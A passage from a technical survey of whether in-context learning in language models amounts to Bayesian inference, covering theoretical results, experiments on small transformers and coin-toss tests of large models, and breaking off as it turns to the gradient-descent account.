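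Müller and colleagues first tested their networks on Gaussian processes, distributions over smooth functions for which the exact answer has a closed form. The networks' predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made the settings of the Gaussian process unknown as well, which rules out a closed form. Their network fitted the data better than two standard approximation methods. On each new dataset, it ran more than 200 times as fast as one and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as the other, not counting the time spent training the network. According to *SelectPFN* (2026), a later network of this type, TabPFN, is competitive with carefully tuned gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, on small and medium-sized tables.

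Such a network may not match the exact posterior. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate three sources of error in its predictions, which the two-task example can illustrate. After three demonstrations of task A, exact inference gives "Polish" 0.84 instead of the true 0.9 because a few examples leave some doubt about the task, and this gap is context error. If task A is more common in practice than the assumed 0.1, the prior is wrong, which causes prior error. If the network outputs 0.80 when exact inference gives 0.84, the difference is amortisation error, the only one of the three that further pretraining on the same prior can reduce.

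Hülskamp and colleagues measured amortisation error against a large Monte Carlo computation and found it small but concentrated on a small share of inputs. More training did not fully remove it. Increasing the number of training datasets beyond about 10,000 reduced the rate at which separately trained networks disagreed on the most likely answer only from 9.1% to 7.6%. They think the remaining errors are probably on inputs that are rare under the prior. Such inputs contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to correct errors on them.

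### From documents to prompts

A prior-data fitted network trains on datasets in the same format as the ones it will receive later. But GPT-3 was trained on text that contained few lists of unrelated labelled examples, and Xie and colleagues wanted to explain why it could use such lists anyway.

In their model, each document has a latent task, which they call a concept. A hidden Markov model generates the text. Its hidden state moves at random from one value to the next and emits a token at each step. The concept sets the probabilities of these moves. The biography concept, for example, makes a move from name to nationality likely. A language model has to infer the concept from the text so far to predict how the document continues, so pretraining on whole documents favours networks that can do this.

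Prompts come from a different process. For each demonstration, it picks a new starting state and runs the hidden Markov model for $k$ tokens under one shared concept $\tau^*$, with the last token as the output. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the demonstrations. Each demonstration looks natural on its own, but the transitions between them are very improbable in a pretraining document. The standard theorems on Bayesian inference do not apply here because they assume independent observations drawn from the modeled distribution.

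Write $S_n$ for $n$ demonstrations with their delimiters. The posterior predictive distribution is then

$$p(y \mid S_n, x) \;\propto\; \int p(y \mid S_n, x, \tau)\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\tau)}\; p(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad r_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \tau)}{p(S_n, x \mid \tau^*)}$$

The quantity $r_n(\tau)$, which the paper writes as $r_n(\theta)$, is a log-likelihood ratio that measures how much better or worse a concept explains the prompt than the true concept does, averaged over the demonstrations. For the true concept it is zero, so the exponential factor stays at 1. In the two-task example, with A as the true task, $r_n$ for task B is $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.6$, and after three demonstrations the factor is down to 0.008. If $r_n$ approaches a negative number for every wrong concept, their terms shrink exponentially and only the true concept is left.

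In that example the demonstrations were independent given the task, so their probabilities multiplied. In a hidden Markov model, each demonstration can affect the next, but delimiters mostly solve this problem. Xie and colleagues assume that certain hidden states always emit the delimiter and that no other state can. At a delimiter, the model must therefore be in one of these states, and earlier text can affect the next demonstration only by affecting which one. The probability of the prompt is then approximately a product of one term per demonstration, with a limited error for each. They also assume a limit on how much more likely the delimiter can be under one concept than under another, because otherwise the delimiters could count as evidence for the wrong concept.

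These steps lead to an upper limit on the ratio as the number of demonstrations grows:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} r_n(\tau) \;<\; -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\tau^* \| \tau) \;+\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} \;+\; \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence against concept $\tau$ from the $j$-th token of a demonstration. The two error terms limit the damage from the unnatural joins, one for the choice of starting state and one for the delimiter. The **distinguishability condition** requires the evidence to exceed the errors for every wrong concept:

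$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\tau^* \| \tau) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} \qquad \text{for all } \tau \ne \tau^*$$

Theorem 1 says that if this condition and the other assumptions hold, then as $n \to \infty$

$$\arg\max_y\, p(y \mid S_n, x) \;\to\; \arg\max_y\, p_{\text{prompt}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{prompt}}$ is the process that generated the prompt. The most probable answer under the pretraining distribution becomes the most probable answer for the prompt's task, so the error rate falls to the lowest any predictor could achieve. The theorem covers only the top answer, so the probabilities may still be wrong.

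The condition depends on the length of each demonstration, not how many there are. Suppose each token supplies 0.3 nats of evidence and each join can remove up to 2 nats. A five-token demonstration supplies only 1.5 nats, which is not enough for the guarantee, and adding more demonstrations of that length does not help because each one adds another join. A ten-token demonstration supplies 3 nats, so the condition holds. Input tokens count as well as output tokens, so a list of famous names is evidence for the biography concept before any nationality appears.

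If some wrong concepts fail the condition, inference may still succeed, because the limit is only an upper bound. Under extra assumptions, two further theorems show that the excess error in this case falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Concepts that are hard to tell apart make similar predictions, so confusing them adds little error.

### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built an artificial language called GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset). Each hidden state combines an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality, and a ten-by-ten table gives the token for each combination. The entity rarely changes from one token to the next, while the property changes often, in a pattern set by the concept. They used five concepts to generate 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. The prompts contained up to 64 demonstrations, each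 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable one, so a perfect predictor would score 100%.

Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. The table gives results for the language with the smallest vocabulary, 50 tokens, with 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens each:

| Network | Parameters | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
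|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one, although their losses were equal. That difference is within the margin of error over five training runs, but a similar gain appeared with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, though not with 150, where both scored about 98%. The LSTM is a clearer case because its loss was slightly higher than that of either larger transformer, yet it was more accurate by over ten points. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. The loss is an average over ordinary documents, in which prompt-like text almost never occurs, so two networks can predict documents equally well but differ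 widely in their accuracy on prompts.

Three variations on a four-layer transformer tested whether the mixture of concepts was responsible:

- After training on documents from a single concept, accuracy did not improve with more demonstrations. With only one concept there is nothing to infer, so training gives a network no reason to learn inference.
- Training on random transitions also failed, even though this data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The network therefore needed more than familiarity with odd jumps like those in the prompts.
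- A network trained on the normal mixture failed on prompts from five new concepts.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes larger experiments that are consistent with the first result. These experiments used up to 16.8 million tasks, made by scrambling the images and labels of handwritten digits. Networks learned new tasks in context only when they were large enough and the collection of training tasks was rich enough.

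Models trained on GINC also reproduced some of the odd behaviour of large language models. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four demonstrations and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. Order could not matter in the two-task example, but it can matter somewhat in a hidden Markov model, because each demonstration depends on the one before. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the network's imperfect training. In a version of GINC with more predictable transitions, a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered as the number grew. GPT-3 showed the same pattern on LAMBADA. The proposed reason is that the prompt's unnatural format initially interferes with the model's predictions.

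A small experiment on GPT-3 itself tested the prediction about length. On short LAMBADA passages, five demonstrations of similar length gave 69.8% accuracy, and five about twice as long gave 70.7%. Repeating the five short ones to fill the same space did not help (69.6%), while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The theory predicts this order, but the differences are too small to add much to the evidence from GINC.

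### Whether the text has to be human language

The log-loss derivation doesn't depend on what the symbols mean. If it explains in-context learning, training on other kinds of sequences with shared hidden structure should produce the ability too. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, 2025) tested this on Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA.

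One experiment tested the genome model Evo2 and the language model Qwen3 on 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. The bits were written as nucleotides for Evo2 and as digits for Qwen3, with a new random assignment of symbols in each trial, so neither family of models could rely on the meaning of a symbol. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. With 128 demonstrations, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model, trained with similar computing power, got almost 35%. The accuracy of guessing the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more examples, so the models were using the relation between inputs and outputs.

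The comparison between Qwen3 and Evo2 is less reliable than the trend within each family. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged in only 12.5% of trials, although it does so easily when the examples appear in a familiar layout with arrows and line breaks. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, not as evidence that it does so better than Qwen3. Evo2 combines attention with another kind of layer, and LSTMs have no attention layers, so in-context learning does not seem to require a pure transformer.

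They are more cautious about what this means for the Bayesian account. Their bit-string rules do not draw on knowledge from pretraining, so they see the results as evidence that the models learned the tasks from the prompt, and as revealing little about how models infer known concepts. They also argue that in-context learning in a general sequence model differs fundamentally from the behaviour of networks trained explicitly on input-output pairs, which can fail just outside their training tasks. For instance, one such network had learned linear functions and cosines but failed on compositions of the two. If this distinction holds, the close match between prior-data fitted networks and Bayes' rule is weak evidence about language models, even though the same derivation applies to both.

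### Assumptions behind the proof

Theorem 1 assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the pretraining documents. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a task that starts at zero. When the true task is missing, more demonstrations shift probability toward whichever available task fits them best, and the predictor's answers can stay wrong. The failure on new concepts in GINC is consistent with this. However, nobody can list the concepts in web text, and a language model might handle a new task by combining familiar parts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might divide into meaning and syntax, so a model could handle a combination of the two that it had never seen.

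Wies and colleagues removed several other restrictions. The original theorem assumes a hidden Markov model, an unlimited number of demonstrations and a language model that fits the pretraining distribution perfectly. Their version allows almost any mixture of tasks, a finite number of demonstrations and imperfect pretraining. They show that the ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong task to its probability under the right one falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The true task must still be in the mixture, with a prior probability above some fixed minimum.

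One of their assumptions is quite demanding, although they call them mild. The central lemma requires the KL divergence between the true task and every other task to exceed $8 \log(1/(c_1 c_2))$. The constant $c_1$ is at most 1 and measures how nearly independent neighbouring passages are, and $c_2$ is a lower limit on the probability of any character in any context. With an alphabet of 100 characters, $c_2$ must be below 0.01, so the threshold is at least 37 nats per demonstration. A demonstration in the two-task example provides 1.6 nats. Long demonstrations could reach 37 nats, but one as short as "Albert Einstein was German" would have to average 1.4 nats per character. The lemma therefore guarantees success only for tasks that are very easy to tell apart, though inference can also work well for other tasks.

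To handle imperfect pretraining, Wies and colleagues also assume that the model's next-token probabilities are within a small error of the true ones after *every* possible string. Training does not guarantee this, because the log loss controls only the average error, weighted by how often each string occurs. Hülskamp and colleagues prove an exact version of the derivation, in which a predictor with the lowest loss has to match the posterior predictive distribution only on contexts that have a nonzero probability in training. On contexts that are possible but very rare, a large error adds almost nothing to the loss. In the theory, a list of unrelated demonstrations is a rare kind of text, so a low pretraining loss does not ensure that a model follows Bayes' rule on in-context learning prompts.

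## How closely do trained models follow Bayes' rule?

A network would match Bayesian inference if it reached the minimum possible loss, but real networks don't reach it. For a simplified transformer trained on regression problems, theoretical results give an upper bound on the remaining error. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments, mostly with coin tosses and other data for which the exact Bayesian prediction is easy to compute.

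### Error bounds for a simplified transformer

Wakayama and Suzuki consider prompts that a random process generates in three steps. It picks one of $T$ task types, such as linear regression, then a function $f$ of that type, such as a particular line, and finally a series of inputs with noisy outputs. The network receives examples $D$ and a new input $x$ and predicts $f(x)$. Its risk is the expected squared error, averaged over prompts with different numbers of examples.

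The best possible prediction is the posterior mean, $M_{\text{Bayes}}$. For any other predictor $M$, the error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - M)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

The cross term vanishes because $f(x) - M_{\text{Bayes}}$ averages to zero given the examples. Suppose the examples leave two equally likely values for $f(x)$, 2 and 4. The Bayesian prediction is 3, with an expected squared error of 1. A network that outputs 3.5 has an expected squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is the Bayes gap. Better pretraining can remove this gap, but reducing the remaining error of 1 requires more examples in the prompt.

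The main theorem limits the gap after pretraining on $N$ prompts with $p$ examples each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Bayes gap}] \;\lesssim\; m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features the network computes from each example, $d$ is the number of input variables plus one, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the examples. With more features, the network can approximate the Bayesian predictor more closely, but it needs more data to train. With the best choice of $m$, the first two terms become $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. If $\alpha = 1$, halving this quantity takes four times as much data with one input variable and about 90 times as much with ten. The term $1/N$ doesn't depend on $p$, so longer prompts cannot fully replace a larger number of prompts, because they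 give more information about the same functions without adding new ones.

A second theorem concerns the posterior variance. It is at most the error of the best method that knows the task type in advance, in the worst case over functions of that type, plus a penalty for not knowing the type. After $k$ examples the penalty is

$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, e^{-D_{\min} k/2} + (T-1)\, e^{-Ck}\right)$$

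where $B$ limits the size of the function values, $\pi$ is the prior probability of the true type, and $D_{\min}$ is the average evidence per example against the wrong type that is hardest to rule out. The rate $C$ also depends on how much the evidence varies between examples. With $\pi = 0.1$ and 1.6 nats of evidence per example, the first term in the brackets falls from 9 to 0.003 within ten examples. Doubt about the type therefore disappears quickly, and what remains is the ordinary difficulty of estimating a function from a few points.

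The gap can widen if the prompt's inputs come from a different distribution than the pretraining inputs. Wakayama and Suzuki show that the change is at most proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two prompt distributions, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. The mismatch adds no such penalty to the posterior variance, which depends on the new problem and not on the network.

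A test of the theory used a network with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression. A formula with both $pN$ and $N$ explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas with only one of $N$ and $p$ explained 3% or less. After about three examples, the network often did nearly as well as a predictor that was given the task type.

The bound on the gap covers only a transformer with uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight and averages their features, so the order of the examples cannot affect its output. The proof does not extend to ordinary softmax attention, where the weights depend on the whole prompt. The theory also assumes a fixed, finite list of task types and pretraining only on regression prompts, so it applies to something like a prior-data fitted network rather than a language model trained on text.

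### Conditions that hold for any prior

Nobody knows a language model's prior over tasks, so it is hard to compare the model directly with Bayes' rule. But Bayesian predictions must meet some conditions whatever the prior, if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the examples does not change their joint probability. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable, unlike the pages of a novel. De Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, a predictor's distribution over sequences is exchangeable if and only if it comes from Bayesian inference over a hidden parameter, with the examples independent given that parameter.

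Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, based tests on this fact. Their motivating example is a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the trial's conclusion depends on which missing result the model fills in first, the company has no reason to trust that conclusion.

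The earlier rule for a coin with a uniform prior on its bias illustrates the conditions. It gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. The sequence heads-heads-tails therefore has probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$, and heads-tails-heads has the same probability, $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{12}$. After either sequence, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.6, as order invariance requires.

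The martingale property concerns data that the predictor generates itself. Suppose the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.6 and draws one more toss from its own distribution. With probability 0.6 it draws heads and its prediction rises to 0.667, and with probability 0.4 it draws tails and its prediction falls to 0.5. The average is $0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, the same as before the draw. A predictor that rose to 0.8 after heads and fell to 0.5 after tails would average 0.68, so its prediction would shift, on average, because of tosses it generated itself. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

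The remaining condition is that uncertainty must shrink at the right rate. The posterior for a coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.14 after 5 heads in 10 tosses, and 0.076 after 20 heads in 40. Four times as much data roughly halves the uncertainty about the bias, but the next toss remains just as unpredictable. Falck and colleagues measure a language model's uncertainty about the bias by having it continue the sequence many times, computing the share of heads in each continuation, and checking how much the shares vary.

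These conditions are necessary for Bayesian inference with exchangeable data, but meeting them doesn't show that the prior is sensible. A predictor that sets the probability of heads to $h/n$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips also satisfies the martingale property and ignores order. After three heads in a row, it would give a fourth head probability 1.

### What the tests found in language models

Falck and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model received a series of observations and generated more. The researchers ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor to measure how much the test statistics vary by chance.

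| Data | Observations given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

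GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian reference on normally distributed data in other settings. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as the number of tosses grew, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when there were few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the right rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that the evidence falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

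An unusual prior would not explain the failures. With 50 tosses, a prior that strongly favours tails changes the range of the test statistics by only around 0.0001 compared with a uniform prior. The violations in long continuations are less surprising. If a model strays from Bayesian behaviour with probability 1% at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this argument and kept most continuations short, so the failures on normal data, at 50 steps, are stronger evidence against Bayesian behaviour than those on 100 coin tosses.

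On coin tosses, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger GPT-3, possibly because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further to follow instructions. The derivation from log loss covers only pretraining, so it gives no reason to expect that a model later trained on other objectives will still make the predictions that minimised that loss.

All of these models are now old, but later work has not settled the question. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the error comes from a poor prior, as many models favour one side of the coin before seeing any tosses. The tosses shown in the prompt also affected the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

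*BayesBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. Models received 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation, from coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently moved close to 0% or 100%. A poor prior can't explain the larger models' error, because no reasonable prior over coins makes tails nearly certain after 25 heads in 100 tosses. The prompt's instruction to predict the next flip may be partly responsible, since the best single guess for a coin that usually lands tails is always tails.

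Results on real data are mixed too. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models to act as a linear model and make predictions for random inputs. The coefficients that best fit these predictions give one sample of the linear model that the language model is implicitly using. Repeating this with 100 wordings of the task gives a prior if the prompt contains no examples, and a posterior if it contains some. They then applied Bayes' rule to the extracted prior by Monte Carlo sampling and compared the result with the extracted posterior. On real datasets, mostly medical, they found that the language model "inconsistently approximates Bayesian inference".

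In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found that transformers trained on bandit problems failed both the invariance and the martingale tests, so training on the right kind of problem does not guarantee a pass either.

### Networks with a known prior

Researchers who train small transformers from scratch set the prior by choosing the training tasks. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained 12-layer transformers on linear functions of ten variables. The weight on the first variable was 3 in half of the functions and −3 in the other half, and the remaining weights were random. The exact Bayesian prediction averages the predictions for the two groups according to their posterior probabilities. The network's error almost exactly matched the error of the Bayesian prediction at every number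 of examples. Two predictors can have equal errors and still give different answers, so Panwar and colleagues also solved for the weights implied by the network's answers. These were almost identical to the Bayesian weights. In ordinary linear regression, reordering the examples did not change the network's performance.

In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of waves to test where a network's biases come from. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the network's predictions from a few examples favoured no particular frequency. When low or high frequencies were more common, its predictions favoured the more common ones. Bayes' rule would produce this pattern, because the posterior stays close to the prior when there is little evidence.

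Whether the networks matched the Bayesian predictor depended on the number of training tasks. In a setup from Raventós and colleagues, each task is a fixed set of regression weights, and every training prompt uses one task from a finite list. The Bayesian predictor for this setup assigns probability only to weights on that list. With up to 64 tasks, the networks behaved like this predictor on new weights. With 4,096 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, which is the Bayesian predictor when weights are drawn from a normal distribution. Between those numbers, the networks first came close to ridge regression and then moved away from it as training continued. The networks trained on many tasks could handle weights that never occurred in training only because they did not follow Bayes' rule for their actual training distribution.

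*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) examines classification. Each prompt contains labelled points from two groups, and the network must predict which group a new point belongs to. Any optimal classifier ranks points by the ratio of their probabilities under the two groups. In one task the groups have different centres, so the ratio depends on where the point lies along the line between them. In the other they share a centre but differ in spread, so the ratio depends only on the point's distance from that centre.

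A two-layer transformer got 83.0% right when the groups differed in spread, compared with 84.0% for an oracle that applied the optimal rule using the true centres and spreads. With different centres, it got 78.3%, compared with 84.6% for the oracle. The network had to estimate the centres and spreads from the examples. Exact Bayesian inference would also fall short of the oracle, so the 6.3-point gap overstates the network's departure from Bayes. Removing position information changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. But when the centres of the groups lay much further from the origin than in training, the correlation between the network's output and the true log-ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. The network had therefore learned an approximation that works on inputs like those in its training data, as one would expect from Wakayama and Suzuki's bound for shifted inputs.

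### Bayesian scaling laws

If a model updates a posterior over tasks, the way its accuracy rises with more demonstrations should have a particular shape. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive the average probability of the next correct example after $n$ demonstrations:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m\, P_m^{Kn+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\, P_m^{Kn}}$$

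Here $\rho_m$ is the prior probability of task $m$, and $P_m$ is the probability that task $m$ gives to a correct example. Applying Bayes' rule once per demonstration gives the exponent $n$, and the factor $K$ lets each demonstration count for more or less than one full update. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the task with the largest $P_m$.

Arora and colleagues fitted this formula to small transformers trained on GINC, Xie and colleagues' artificial language. They compared it with a power law, a power law with an upper limit and a logistic curve, none of which involves Bayes' rule. The logistic curve was slightly better than the others when they fitted all the data. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula was the most accurate, with a relative error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best. The fitted priors were roughly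 equal for the five concepts, as they were in the training data. Longer demonstrations gave a higher $K$, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' result that longer examples provide more evidence.

Arora and colleagues also used the fitted quantities to describe the effect of supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the networks on text from one of the five concepts. After enough of this training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that concept, and larger networks needed more training to reach the shift. With less fine-tuning, the prior over concepts changed much more than the probabilities within each concept. Fine-tuning these networks therefore acted partly like changing the prior, which later demonstrations could still outweigh.

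On seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula's average error was 0.163 and the logistic curve's was 0.160. Most differences between the formulas were too small to be statistically significant. Arora and colleagues accept that they have not shown that language models are Bayesian learners, since other curves fit equally well.

### How much order dependence costs

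If a model's answer to even one prompt changes with the order of independent examples, the model is not doing *exact* Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. But such a prompt gives little information about the size of the error. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the error in log loss. When the data come from the Bayesian predictor's own distribution, a model's extra loss is again a KL divergence, here summed over the steps.

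They then separate the part due to order. Write $b$ for the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ for the model's prediction with the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ for its average over orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.5 with the tosses in one order and 0.7 in the other. The average is correct, so the whole error is $J$, which is 0.021 nats per prediction. The difference of 20 percentage points adds so little to the log loss that removing it would hardly help, which helps to explain why order effects remain after pretraining.

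After 256 coin tosses, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 for the 14-billion version. Chlon and colleagues first mixed the model's probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid extreme values. With so many tosses, almost any reasonable method gives the same answer, so they also compared the models with the running frequency of heads on short sequences. After four tosses, the smaller model's predictions, averaged over orders, were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the running frequency by 0.13 bits. By 256 tosses there was no difference. There was also no consistent difference between the Bayesian reference and "add-one smoothing", a common correction for small samples. This is unavoidable because add-one smoothing is Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, the rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ from the coin example.

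Further experiments traced the order effects to positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Small transformers trained without them, and with an output that pools all positions, gave the same prediction for every order. In Qwen2.5, restarting the position count at each demonstration cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 on coin-like data, but raised the loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task in which the first demonstration mattered more than the others, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The model needs position information for tasks of that kind, and it can't stop using it for tasks in which order is irrelevant.

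On ordinary benchmarks, order effects raise the loss by different amounts depending on the task and model. Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. Averaging over the orders lowered the loss by only 0.002 nats and did not reliably raise accuracy. When the task was to answer questions from a set of text passages in no particular order, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5, about ten times the 0.010 for Llama 3.1.

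These figures are consistent with the failed martingale tests. Log loss measures each prediction on real data, so an error at one step does not affect the data used at the next. In the martingale tests, the model takes its own output as input, so a small bias can grow with every step. A model may therefore approximate Bayes' rule well when predicting the next label but poorly when the drug company uses it to simulate 50 patients.

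### When order should matter

Even a perfect Bayesian predictor can be sensitive to the order of its observations if some of its hypotheses are. If we add to the uniform coin example a 1% prior probability that heads and tails strictly alternate, the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.5 after three heads followed by three tails, but 0.71 after heads-tails-heads-tails-heads-tails, which has the same counts. Order carries information in much text, such as diaries, rankings and arguments, so a model trained on text should give some weight to order-dependent patterns. Panwar and colleagues likewise warn that order effects make the Bayesian account more complicated for real language models than for their small networks.

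This also weakens Falck and colleagues' conclusion that a model that fails the martingale test is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". A language model's next-token probabilities define a distribution over whole texts, so its predictions are always the correct conditional probabilities of *some* distribution. A failed test shows that this distribution is not exchangeable, and neither is the distribution of natural text. Their strongest response is that a Bayesian predictor would treat the data as exchangeable after fifty random tosses, which rule out strict alternation. But subtler patterns, such as a coin whose bias slowly drifts, would take longer to rule out, and nobody knows how much prior weight a language model gives them.

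This defence makes the hypothesis unfalsifiable if it allows any prior over any kind of sequence. Every language model would then be Bayesian, because its own distribution over texts could serve as the only hypothesis. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that Bayesian learning requires a prior and a likelihood, whereas in-context learning produces the predictive distribution directly and leaves both implicit.

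The claim is testable only if researchers fix these two ingredients before looking at the predictions. Panwar and colleagues could do so because they had chosen the training tasks. Their networks trained on 4,096 tasks failed the test because they matched the Bayesian predictor for a different prior. Someone free to choose the prior afterwards would have counted the same result as a success. Gupta and colleagues' explanation that a language model's prior is at fault is a testable prediction only if researchers measure the prior before the first toss and then hold it fixed, much as Capstick and colleagues did for linear models. The weaker claim that models are *approximately* Bayesian also needs a limit on the allowed error and a rival method that would exceed it.

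## Can a forward pass carry out gradient descent?

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a well-trained network should make, but not how the network computes them. One proposal is that attention layers carry out gradient descent on the demonstrations, so that the forward pass fits a small regression model held in the activations. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on regression problems rather than from language models. In these small transformers, researchers can compare a network's predictions, and sometimes its weights, with those of a known algorithm.

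### Learning functions from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on prompts that alternate inputs with function values, $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$. Each input had 20 variables. For each prompt, a program drew a new function $f$ from a chosen class, and the network learned to predict each value from the pairs before it. The networks had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. They started from random weights and trained only on these prompts, not on text. In the linear case, they trained on 32 million prompts.

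The table compares the networks, one for each class of functions, with standard algorithms. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Class of functions | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Standard algorithm's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 0.02 | Least squares: 0 |
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | Least squares: 0 |
| Linear, only 3 non-zero weights | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso: 0.08 |
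| Two-layer neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | Same network trained with Adam: 0.17 |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost: 0.62 |

Lasso is least squares with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. It has no closed-form solution, so programs usually find it in many small steps, while the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained needed one forward pass. On decision trees, the transformer did far better than the standard methods. One of these, XGBoost, which combines many trees, improved to 0.31 when given only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these decision trees use. The transformer also had the advantage over XGBoost of having trained on a huge number of trees from the same distribution.

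Memorizing the training functions can't explain the linear results, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors from training would give an error of about 0.2 on a new function. The network also differed from least squares, which gives perfect answers from 40 noiseless examples at any input scale. The network's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58 when all the inputs were three times as large as in training. These comparisons of accuracy leave the network's procedure unknown, so other researchers chose an algorithm first and wrote down weights that make a transformer follow it.

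### One attention layer as one gradient step

The best-known construction is due to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It begins with an ordinary linear model $y = Wx$ and the squared loss on $N$ demonstrations:

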